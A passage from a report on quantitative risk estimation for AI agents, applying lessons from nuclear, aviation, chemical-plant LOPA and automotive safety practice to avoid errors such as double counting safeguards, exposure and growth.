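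If better models came with better safeguards, the covariance would be negative. If the new model's safeguards failed with probability 0.06 instead of 0.16, the correct average would be 25.4 harms, but multiplying the averages would give 28.9, which is 3.5 too high.

The gap is small here because the two cases aren't very far apart. If one case had 10 events a year with a 1% chance of safeguard failure, and the other had 1,000 events a year with a 50% chance, the correct average would be about 250 harms a year, but multiplying the averages would give 129.

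Other shortcuts go wrong in different directions.

| Method | Harms per year |
|---|---|
| Average the two totals (correct) | 49.4 |
| Average the frequency and the probability, then multiply | 45.9 |
| Average N, r, b₁ and b₂ separately, then multiply | 66.2 |
| Calculate harms once, at the average capability | 41.1 |

Averaging each term separately gives too high a figure because N is high when r is low. Multiplying an average N of 70 million by an average r of 0.000007 gives 490 events a year, more than either case produces. The last row assumes that harms grow by the same factor with each equal step in capability. A model halfway between the two in capability would then cause 41.1 harms, the geometric mean of 22 and 76.8.

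A realistic model has more than two cases and needs Monte Carlo sampling. The analyst should draw the capability level first and then N, r and the b terms for that level, just as Murray and colleagues draw causes before their effects. Reporting the spread as well as the average is useful because neither case in the example produces close to the average of 49 harms.

### Failures that also disable a safeguard

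Nuclear engineers have long dealt with initiating events and safeguard failures that share a cause. NRC's *Issue 65* concerns the cooling water that many parts of a reactor plant depend on, including the seals of the pumps that move coolant through the reactor. At some plants, losing this water also stops the backup supply to the seals. The seals then probably fail within about half an hour, and the reactor starts to leak coolant. The emergency pumps that should replace the coolant may need the same cooling water, so losing it can both cause the leak and disable the main defence against it.

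Estimates of how often losing cooling water would melt a reactor core ranged from 2 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, mainly because plant designs differ. The NRC used the higher figure and treated a melt as certain once the water was lost, though it thought the probability might be as low as 50%. If an analyst had instead used a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 for the emergency pumps, taken from tests with the cooling water running, the estimate would have been 1 in 10 million per reactor-year, a thousand times lower.

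The proposed remedy was an extra steam-driven pump that needed neither the cooling water nor mains electricity and would have cost about $15 million per plant. The NRC later examined a similar problem at sites where several reactors can share another water supply. Losing that supply could also damage the seals and stop the emergency pumps, unless operators could bring in water from the neighbouring reactor.

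EPRI's *Support System Initiating Events* (2008), a guide that the US power industry's research institute wrote with the NRC, defines a category for failures that shut down the reactor and also disable all or part of a system that would normally respond. IAEA's *Defining initiating events for purposes of probabilistic safety assessment* (1993) likewise puts these "common cause initiators" in their own category. The safety systems are far more likely to fail after one of these events than after others, so even a rare one can matter.

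Even the nuclear industry hasn't fully settled how to treat shared causes. When one electrical distribution point fails and shuts down the plant, others of the same design may be more likely to fail too. EPRI found no consensus in 2008 on how to include this dependence in the calculation.

An AI agent can cause the same problem by deleting a database together with its backup. Suppose 2% of the new model's initiating events do this. Harms rise only 6%, from 76.8 to 81.4 a year, because the backup often failed anyway. If the backup normally failed just 1% of the time, the same 2% would triple the harms, from 3.1 to 9.2 a year. Shared failures therefore matter most when the safeguards are otherwise good. The model should treat these events as a separate sequence with b₂ set to 1.

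### Accident rates and air traffic

According to the White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security's *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997), the aviation accident rate fell sharply between 1950 and 1970 but then stayed flat for two decades. The rate was already low, at 0.3 fatal accidents per million departures in the United States, but exposure was growing with traffic, so a constant rate meant more accidents. Boeing projected that unless the rate fell, an airliner would crash somewhere in the world almost every week by 2015.

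The White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security called for an 80% cut in the rate of fatal accidents within ten years. It also thought the US Federal Aviation Administration couldn't rely on hands-on inspections to ensure safety in such a fast-growing industry. AI companies have a similar problem with human review.

GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2000), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, illustrates the argument with numbers. Commercial flights had averaged six fatal accidents a year in 1994–96, and at a constant accident rate the number would reach nine by 2007. The rate had to fall by a third just to keep the number at six. An 80% cut in the rate would have reduced the number to about two.

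Three sources give different figures for the outcome:

- Arkansas Online (2007) reported at the ten-year deadline that the fatal accident rate had fallen by about 65%, to one in about 4.5 million departures.
- AeroSafety World (2007) gave a figure of 73% for the risk of fatal accidents. A joint team from government and industry had estimated how much each of its safety projects would reduce the risk of past accidents happening again, giving severe accidents more weight.
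- FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) reports that the fatality risk fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008.

The target was for the rate of fatal accidents, which the 65% figure measures most directly, so the industry probably missed the target. But if traffic grew by the 50% that GAO's projection implies, a 65% lower rate would still have cut the number of fatal accidents by almost half.

Air traffic grew slowly compared with the use of AI. The FAA expected large airlines to grow by 4% a year, and at that pace a sixfold increase takes about 46 years. Aviation planners could also forecast traffic growth on the assumption that safety work would barely change it. With AI, the improvement that lowers the error rate may be one of the main reasons use grows.

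### Limits per use and limits on the total

The American aviation programme set a limit of each kind. For commercial flights, the goal was a lower accident rate, so the permitted number of accidents grew with traffic. For general aviation, which includes private planes and helicopters, the goal was a fixed limit of 350 fatal accidents in 2007. The GAO criticised this limit as too easy because there had been only 354 fatal accidents in 1999. But flight hours were expected to grow by nearly 19%, so meeting it would have required a rate about 17% lower.

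Checking a limit on the total doesn't require measuring exposure, which is a practical advantage. The FAA considered its figures for general aviation flight hours too unreliable for calculating accident rates, because they came from a voluntary survey. For commercial flights, the FAA measured exposure in departures and the Department of Transportation in hours. The GAO preferred departures because most accidents happen during take-off or landing.

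*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes similar differences between industries. US aviation rules limit failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to one per billion flight hours, while nuclear limits are usually per reactor-year. Both allow more accidents as the industry grows. The aviation limit allows 0.018 such failures for the nearly 18 million hours that US commercial aircraft flew in 1999, and 0.024 for the 24 million hours forecast for 2007.

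Whether the new AI model passes depends on which kind of limit a regulator sets. Suppose each limit equals the old model's record.

| Limit | Old model | New model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms per million actions | 1.1 | 0.64 | Passes |
| Harms per million tasks | 22 | 25.6 | Fails narrowly |
| Harms per year | 22 | 76.8 | Fails by a factor of 3.5 |

A limit on harms per action is the easiest for a more autonomous model to meet, because splitting the same work into more actions lowers the rate. A limit per task better reflects the risk a customer takes by handing over one job. Only a limit on total harms restrains the growth in harm from wider use. To stay within a total of 22 harms over 120 million actions, the new model could cause no more than 0.18 harms per million actions, less than a third of its actual rate.

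A limit on the total can also block a change that makes people safer. Suppose people used to do the 2 million additional tasks themselves and caused 40 harms per million, or 80 a year. Adding the old model's 22 gives a previous total of 102, so the new model's 76.8 is an improvement. A regulator that held the new model to 22 harms would prevent this improvement. The limit should therefore apply to the net change in harm.

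Koessler and colleagues point out that a limit should be stricter when it covers a smaller part of the overall risk. The US once had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast from a rocket launch. When regulators combined them, they set the new limit at 100 in a million, close to the sum of 90. In the same way, if ten AI companies are each allowed to cause 22 harms a year, the public may suffer 220. A regulator that wants to limit the total has to divide it among the companies and revise the shares when a new one enters the market.

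Koessler and colleagues also recommend stating increases in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. In the example with two task classes, irreversible harms rise 35-fold and reversible ones about threefold, but that amounts to 24 more irreversible harms a year and 49 more reversible ones. The irreversible harms may still deserve more attention if each one is bad enough.

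Many AI companies instead use capability thresholds, which require extra safety measures once a model can do certain things. Koessler and colleagues favour relying mainly on these for now, because companies can measure capabilities more reliably than risk, but they want risk estimates to help set the thresholds. A capability threshold alone is not enough for accidents like those in the example, since the same model causes 10 harms a year under tight limits and 77 without them. It would also need conditions on how many tasks the model does and how much of its work people check.

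## How effects get counted twice, and how to prevent it

Double counting means letting one effect change two terms of a calculation when it should change only one. It is easy to confuse with one cause having several effects. Replacing the old model with the new one changed the number of tasks, the actions per task, the event rate, the review coverage and the detection probability. These changes are separate, so counting all of them is not double counting. For example, people handed over 3 million tasks instead of 1 million and checked 60% of actions instead of 80%. An operator could confirm either figure from its records without knowing the other.

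One test for double counting is to remove a change from one term and see whether the calculation then leaves out something that happened. For example, an analyst trying too hard to avoid double counting might assume that the doubled actions per task already account for autonomy, and so keep review coverage at 80%. Review then fails with probability 0.52 instead of 0.64, and the total comes to 62.4 harms a year instead of the correct 76.8. This calculation leaves out the actions that people stopped checking, so the change in coverage belongs in the review term.

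### Three errors in the new-model example

Growth is the easiest effect to count twice. A safety team forecasts 480 initiating events for the new model's first year, using next year's exposure, which already includes a tripling in the number of tasks. Someone else hears about the tripling and multiplies the forecast by three, getting 1,440 events and 230 harms a year. Checking the units won't reveal the mistake, because a ratio has no unit. Dividing the events by the event rate will reveal it, because 1,440 events at 0.000004 per action would take 360 million actions, and the team forecast only 120 million. The analyst can either drop the extra factor or start from the old model's 200 events and apply each change once (200 × 3 × 2 × 0.4 = 480).

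Counting a safeguard twice makes the risk look too small. Suppose the operator's log records a wrong command only if it takes effect, so commands that reviewers stop never appear in it. The log contains 307 events for the year. An analyst who treats these as the initiating events multiplies them by the probability that review fails (0.64) and the probability that the backup fails (0.25), and gets 49 harms. The mistake shows up at the backup, which the calculation implies is needed 197 times a year when it is actually needed 307 times. The quick fix is to leave out review and multiply 307 by 0.25, which gives 76.8 harms.

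The better fix is to also log the commands that reviewers stop. Otherwise the measured event rate depends on how much people check. If review coverage rose from 60% to 80%, the log would shrink from 307 events to 250, and the model would seem to make errors 19% less often even though it hadn't changed.

Autonomy leads to another mistake. An analyst may reason that only unreviewed actions are dangerous and count just those as exposure. With 60% coverage, that leaves 48 million actions and 192 events. If the analyst still multiplies by 0.64 for review, the total is 31 harms. But review can't stop errors in actions that nobody reviews. The flaw is plainest at full coverage, where this method gives zero exposure and therefore zero harm, even though reviewers miss 40% of the errors they look at. One repair is to count every action in N. Another is to treat the two groups separately:

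- The unreviewed actions produce 192 events, all of which reach the backup, and 48 harms.
- The reviewed actions produce 288 events, of which reviewers miss 115, and 28.8 harms.

Together these make 76.8 again.

The next table applies each method to both models.

| Method | Harms, old model | Harms, new model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22 | 76.8 | 3.5-fold |
| Growth counted twice | 22 | 230 | 10.5-fold |
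| Review counted twice | 9.7 | 49 | 5.1-fold |
| Only unreviewed actions counted, review still credited | 4.4 | 31 | 7-fold |

The last two methods understate the harm from each model but overstate the increase, because they count the weakening of review twice. Double counting can therefore reassure a reader who wants to know the level of risk and alarm one who wants to know how much it has changed.

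Two errors can also partly cancel. An analyst who counts only unreviewed actions and also triples the events gets 92 harms, just 20% above the right answer, so a plausible total is weak evidence that the calculation is correct.

### Safeguards already in the event frequency

Chemical engineers have long made and corrected such mistakes. In the 1990s, companies developed layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a simplified way to judge whether a process has enough safeguards. It uses the same kind of multiplication as the main equation, but usually only to the nearest factor of ten. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) defines a protection layer as something that can stop the accident independently of the initiating event and of the other layers.

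In December 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at Buncefield, a fuel depot in the UK, and the vapour exploded. The Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* gives detailed advice on using layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to prevent a repeat. When the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) reviewed the first LOPA studies that followed the explosion, it found mistakes in handling the number of filling operations and double counting of the benefit from human tasks.

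The Process Safety Leadership Group recommends identifying initiating events with a demand tree, a diagram that traces a hazard back step by step to its possible causes. Analysts must leave all protective measures off the diagram so that they don't count a safeguard twice, first in a lower event frequency and again in the safeguard's own failure probability. This also helps them notice causes that no safeguard covers. For an AI agent, the diagram would include a wrong delete command even if a reviewer would almost certainly reject it.

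Data from real plants often break this rule. Bridges and Dowell, who helped invent LOPA, report with Massello in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (2026) that plant staff who claim unusually reliable equipment may not have counted failures that somebody found and corrected before they caused trouble. This is the same mistake as logging only the 307 commands that got past review.

Some checks could reasonably be counted either in the initiating event frequency or as a separate safeguard. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) uses the example of a fuel depot that fills a tank 50 times a year. Workers open the valves to the wrong tank once in 200 attempts, which makes 50 × 0.005 = 0.25 initiating events a year. Suppose a supervisor's check would catch half of these errors. The analyst can lower the frequency to 0.125,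 or keep it at 0.25 and count the check as a safeguard that fails half the time. Doing both counts the check twice and gives 0.0625, half the correct figure. The Process Safety Leadership Group allows either treatment of this kind of check, depending on the circumstances.

By contrast, the group counts people's checks on their own work as part of their basic reliability, so these checks don't normally get separate credit. The same reasoning applies to an agent that rereads its commands before issuing them. If the event rate comes from commands the agent issued, the rereading has already lowered it, and adding "self-check" as a safeguard would count the benefit twice.

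Counting one person as two safeguards causes a similar problem. Bridges and colleagues advise that the same work group should appear only once in a scenario. The Process Safety Leadership Group asks analysts to explain why a checker would notice an error the first person missed. If the checker sees the same information, or learns from the first person which valve to look at, the check may add nothing. Similarly, if a user misunderstands the task when approving an agent's command, they have the same misunderstanding when they later watch it run. The later check needs a failure probability measured on errors the user has already missed.

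Equipment can also get credit twice. Bridges and colleagues have seen companies count one safety system, with two sensors, two valves and a shared controller, as two separate systems. Suppose the controller fails 1% of the time and each sensor-and-valve pair fails 5% of the time. The whole system fails about 1.2% of the time, because either the controller fails or both pairs do. An analyst who treats it as two independent systems, each with its own controller, gets 0.35%. An analyst could make the same mistake with two automatic monitors that share an AI model, as the sensor-and-valve pairs share a controller.

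### Conditions that the count already includes

Some accidents need a particular condition as well as an initiating event. For example, a tank can overflow only while someone is filling it. LOPA analysts call this an enabling condition and give it a probability. AIChE requires that this probability times the frequency of the initiating event equal how many times a year a situation arises that could lead to an accident.

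Multiplying a frequency by the probability of a condition counts that condition twice if the frequency already includes it. In Chambers's example, each filling takes 24 hours, so 50 fillings take up about 14% of the year. An analyst might multiply the 0.25 wrong-tank errors by 0.14 because the tank is at risk for only 14% of the time. But workers make this error only when they fill a tank, and the number of fillings is already in the calculation. The extra factor would understate the risk by a factor of about seven. The Process Safety Leadership Group therefore rules it out for errors in carrying out a task.

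A level gauge is different because it can fail at any time. If workers reliably test it before each filling, only failures during the filling matter, and the 14% is correct. If nobody tests it, a gauge that broke last week is still broken when the filling starts, so most of the year's failures can cause an overflow.

AI agents present both situations. N counts actions, so it already leaves out the hours when agents are idle, and an analyst shouldn't reduce it again because the agents work only eight hours a day. But a monitor that crashes overnight may still be down when the agents start work in the morning, and multiplying its crash rate by the fraction of the day that agents work would then understate the risk.

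A condition can also share a cause with the initiating event. Bridges and colleagues consider a heated water pipe in Houston that loses power once a year. Freezing weather occurs on about 2% of days, so the pipe should freeze about once in 50 years. But freezing weather causes some power failures. If it caused all of them, the pipe would freeze every year. An operator of AI agents could make the same mistake with a backup that is unavailable 2% of the time. If agents issue 100 wrong commands a year, the operator might expect two to coincide with an outage. But if outages confuse the agents and cause half of the wrong commands, at least 50 will coincide with one.

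Here the analyst has left out a dependence rather than counted an effect twice, but the first step in fixing it is still to check which assumptions about the other numbers are built into each one.

In an AIChE example, nitrogen can leak into a small building, but only some leaks remove enough oxygen to endanger people. The analyst can correctly count either every leak and multiply by the share that are dangerous, or only the leaks large enough to be dangerous. With ten leaks a year, two of them dangerous, both methods give two. Counting only the dangerous leaks and then multiplying by one-fifth gives 0.4, which is too low because it applies the dangerous share twice. An analyst counting mistaken delete commands can likewise count all of them and multiply by the share that hit data somebody needed, or count only the ones that did.

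### Consequences that already include a safeguard

In LOPA, a "conditional modifier" is a probability that applies after something has escaped, such as the chance that a gas ignites or that a person is nearby. AIChE's *When AND When NOT to Use Enabling Conditions and Conditional Modifiers* warns that some companies already account for these probabilities when they rate an accident's severity. Multiplying by them separately would count them twice.

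This can easily happen with the average cost of an AI error. Suppose each of the new model's 307 wrong commands that get past review costs $400 if the backup fails and nothing if it works. The yearly loss is 76.8 × $400, or about $31,000. The operator's accounts may instead list the average cost per wrong command, which is $100 because the backup worked three times out of four. Multiplying this average by all 307 commands gives the same $31,000. Multiplying it by the 76.8 harms gives less than $8,000, which is too low because it counts the backup's effect twice, once in the number of harms and again in the average cost.

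The Process Safety Leadership Group uses evacuation as an example. If analysts have credited an alarm with getting people out of danger, they shouldn't also use the alarm to justify a lower probability that someone is present. When two such factors depend on each other, the group's rule is that analysts claim the reduction only once and decide which factor to apply it to.

Experts disagree about whether to use these factors. AIChE accepts them when a company wants a best estimate of risk, since assuming that every gas leak ignites could lead the company to spend money in the wrong place. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Conditional Modifiers and Enabling Events*, recommend generally avoiding them. They reviewed about 200 scenarios at one large client and concluded that the client had misused the probability that a vessel bursts and the probability that someone is present about 90%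 of the time, and the share of time at risk in essentially every case.

The 90% figure may be unusually high. The review covered a single client, which had a strong motive to use these factors because it could not otherwise meet its very strict risk targets. The reviewers were also already critics of the factors and judged their use by their own rules. An AI developer that must stay below a risk limit will be similarly tempted to add one more factor smaller than one.

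A ban would be hard to apply to AI risk models because they need the share of actions in each task class to distinguish sending an email from drafting one. An analyst can get some of the same protection by counting the actions in each class directly from logs instead of multiplying a total by an estimated share.

### Exposure in car safety

The word "exposure" can itself cause double counting, because its meaning varies between fields. ISO 26262 is the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. According to the consultancy Kugler Maag, engineers who apply it rate exposure on five levels, from E0 to E4, by how often a driving situation arises or how long it lasts.

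Which question the engineer asks depends on the fault. A broken airbag causes no harm until there is a collision, so the engineer asks how often collisions happen. Headlights that fail at night are dangerous immediately, so the engineer asks how much of the driving takes place at night. This resembles the difference between a gauge that stays broken until the next filling and one that workers test before filling.

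A rating like this describes how common a situation is. If twice as many people bought the car and drove it the same way, the number of night-time headlight failures would double, but the rating would stay the same. Anyone estimating yearly accidents across all the cars has to include the fleet's size separately, and only once.

In this report's equation, the closest equivalent to the car industry's "exposure" is the share of actions in a task class, which is one factor of N. Confusing that share with N leads to large errors. For example, 8% of the new model's actions are irreversible, so it takes 9.6 million irreversible actions a year and causes 24.6 irreversible harms. An analyst used to the car industry might see "exposure: 9.6 million", take it for the total number of actions, and multiply by 8% to allow for how rare irreversible actions are. This would count the 8% twice and give 2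 harms a year instead of 24.6.

### Estimates that include more than the question asked for

Double counting is hardest to spot when one of the counts is hidden in an expert's judgement. Suppose an analyst asks cybersecurity experts how likely an attack is to succeed once attackers have a better AI model. An expert may picture criminals trying repeatedly, and give the chance that they eventually get in. If the analyst then multiplies this by a larger number of attempts, the growth in attempts is counted in both numbers, and the analyst can't see this from the arithmetic.

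The question should therefore state what counts as one attempt, who makes it and how many others are under way. It also helps to ask experts to write down their assumptions, so that the analyst can compare them with the figures elsewhere in the model. If an expert says that a large number of attacks would overwhelm the defenders and make each attack more likely to succeed, that is a real effect on the success probability. The analyst should keep it and make sure the expert assumed the same number of attacks as the model uses.

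Failure rates can also lead to double counting. When an operator measures how often a new model fails in everyday use, the rate already reflects the harder and riskier work people now give it. An analyst who then raises the rate because the work has become riskier counts that effect twice. The same adjustment would be right for a rate measured on the old mix of tasks, so the analyst needs to know which tasks the rate came from before adjusting it.

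Measuring a separate rate for each task class avoids double counting, because a shift towards riskier work then changes only the number of actions in each class. If only an overall rate is available, the analyst should use it unadjusted when forecasting for the same mix of work. The greater harm from a failure in riskier work still belongs in the consequence.

### A checking procedure

These five steps would catch most of the errors above:

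1. Define the initiating event so that it comes before every safeguard that has its own b.
2. Write the unit beside each term.
3. List every effect with the one term that carries it.
4. State what each estimate holds fixed.
5. Recompute a total that is already known.

For the new model, the initiating event is a wrong command the agent issues, whether or not anyone stops it, so the operator has to record rejected commands too. If the operator can't, the analyst should start the sequence after review and leave b₁ out.

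Units catch some mistakes immediately, such as multiplying two frequencies. But they don't catch a stray ratio or a repeated probability, which is why the list of effects is necessary. The list for the new model could look like this:

| Effect | Term that carries it | Where it might slip in again |
|---|---|---|
| People hand over more tasks | Tasks, in N | A growth factor applied to the events |
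| Agents take more actions per task | Actions per task, in N | An event rate per task |
| The model errs less per action | Event rate, r | A separate "safer model" discount on harms |
| People check a smaller share of actions | Coverage, in b₁ | An N that counts only unreviewed actions |
| Reviewers catch fewer of the errors they check | Detection, in b₁ | A lower coverage figure to represent the same lapse |
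| More of the work is irreversible | Actions in each class, in N | A higher overall event rate |

Autonomy has two lines in the table because it affects both actions per task and coverage. An analyst who labels an entry only "autonomy" can't tell whether a second entry is a duplicate.

The last column matters most when different people supply the numbers. The new model's rate of 0.00016 initiating events per task already reflects the 40 actions in each task. If one team supplies that rate and another doubles it because tasks are now twice as long, the total comes to 154 harms.

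The notes for each estimate should state what it holds fixed, so that later users know when to replace it. They should give the workload and error rate behind each detection figure, the model version, the tools the agent can use and the mix of tasks behind r. The Process Safety Leadership Group warns that the number of tank fillings can change with ordinary business without anyone realising that the risk calculation depends on it. Bridges and colleagues have yet to find a company that properly tracks changes in its enabling conditions and conditional modifiers. AI companies can change a default setting overnight, so their estimates may go out of date faster.

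An analyst can test the whole calculation by recomputing a year whose total is known, but some errors don't show up in every year. For the old model's last year, counting review twice gives 9.7 harms and counting only unreviewed actions gives 4.4. Both are clearly wrong if the operator recorded about 22. Counting growth twice still gives 22, because use has not grown yet. To catch that error, the analyst has to recompute a year after use has grown or test the method on an earlier expansion.

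The analyst should compare intermediate counts as well as harms. If 22 harms are expected in a year, chance alone would usually put the number between 13 and 31, so a small error could go unnoticed. The old model predicts only 0.7 irreversible harms a year, so a single year's record rules out very little. Counts of wrong commands and of times people needed the backup are larger and vary less in proportion.

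Underreporting of near misses can make this check unreliable. Bridges and colleagues think the chemical industry should report 20 to 100 near misses for every actual loss, but estimate that it reports about two.

They also compare predicted and actual accidents at nuclear power plants. They say licensing calculations put the chance of a core meltdown at one in a million per reactor-year, while five to eight meltdowns in about 9,000 reactor-years imply a rate nearer one in a thousand. The gap is probably smaller, since the NRC's estimate for the loss of cooling water alone was as high as 1 in 10,000, but the actual rate is still six to nine times higher than that. A comparison like this shows that a model is wrong but not why, and an overlooked cause is as likely an explanation as a safeguard counted twice.

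The procedure lists each effect separately, but it can't predict how one effect will change another over time. The Process Safety Leadership Group notes that people may take less care when they know someone will check their work, so adding a check can raise the frequency of errors. Suppose the new model's operator adds an automatic check that independently stops half of the errors that get past review. If users keep reviewing 60% of actions, harms fall from 76.8 to 38.4 a year. If they respond to the check by reviewing only 30%, harms fall only to 49.2.

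Harm can also change how people use AI. After a serious loss, managers may require more approvals, and customers may hand over fewer tasks. An analyst can account for this by calculating one month at a time and letting each month's harms change the next month's coverage and use. This requires estimates of how strongly people react, which have to come from experiments or from observing users after a safeguard changes.
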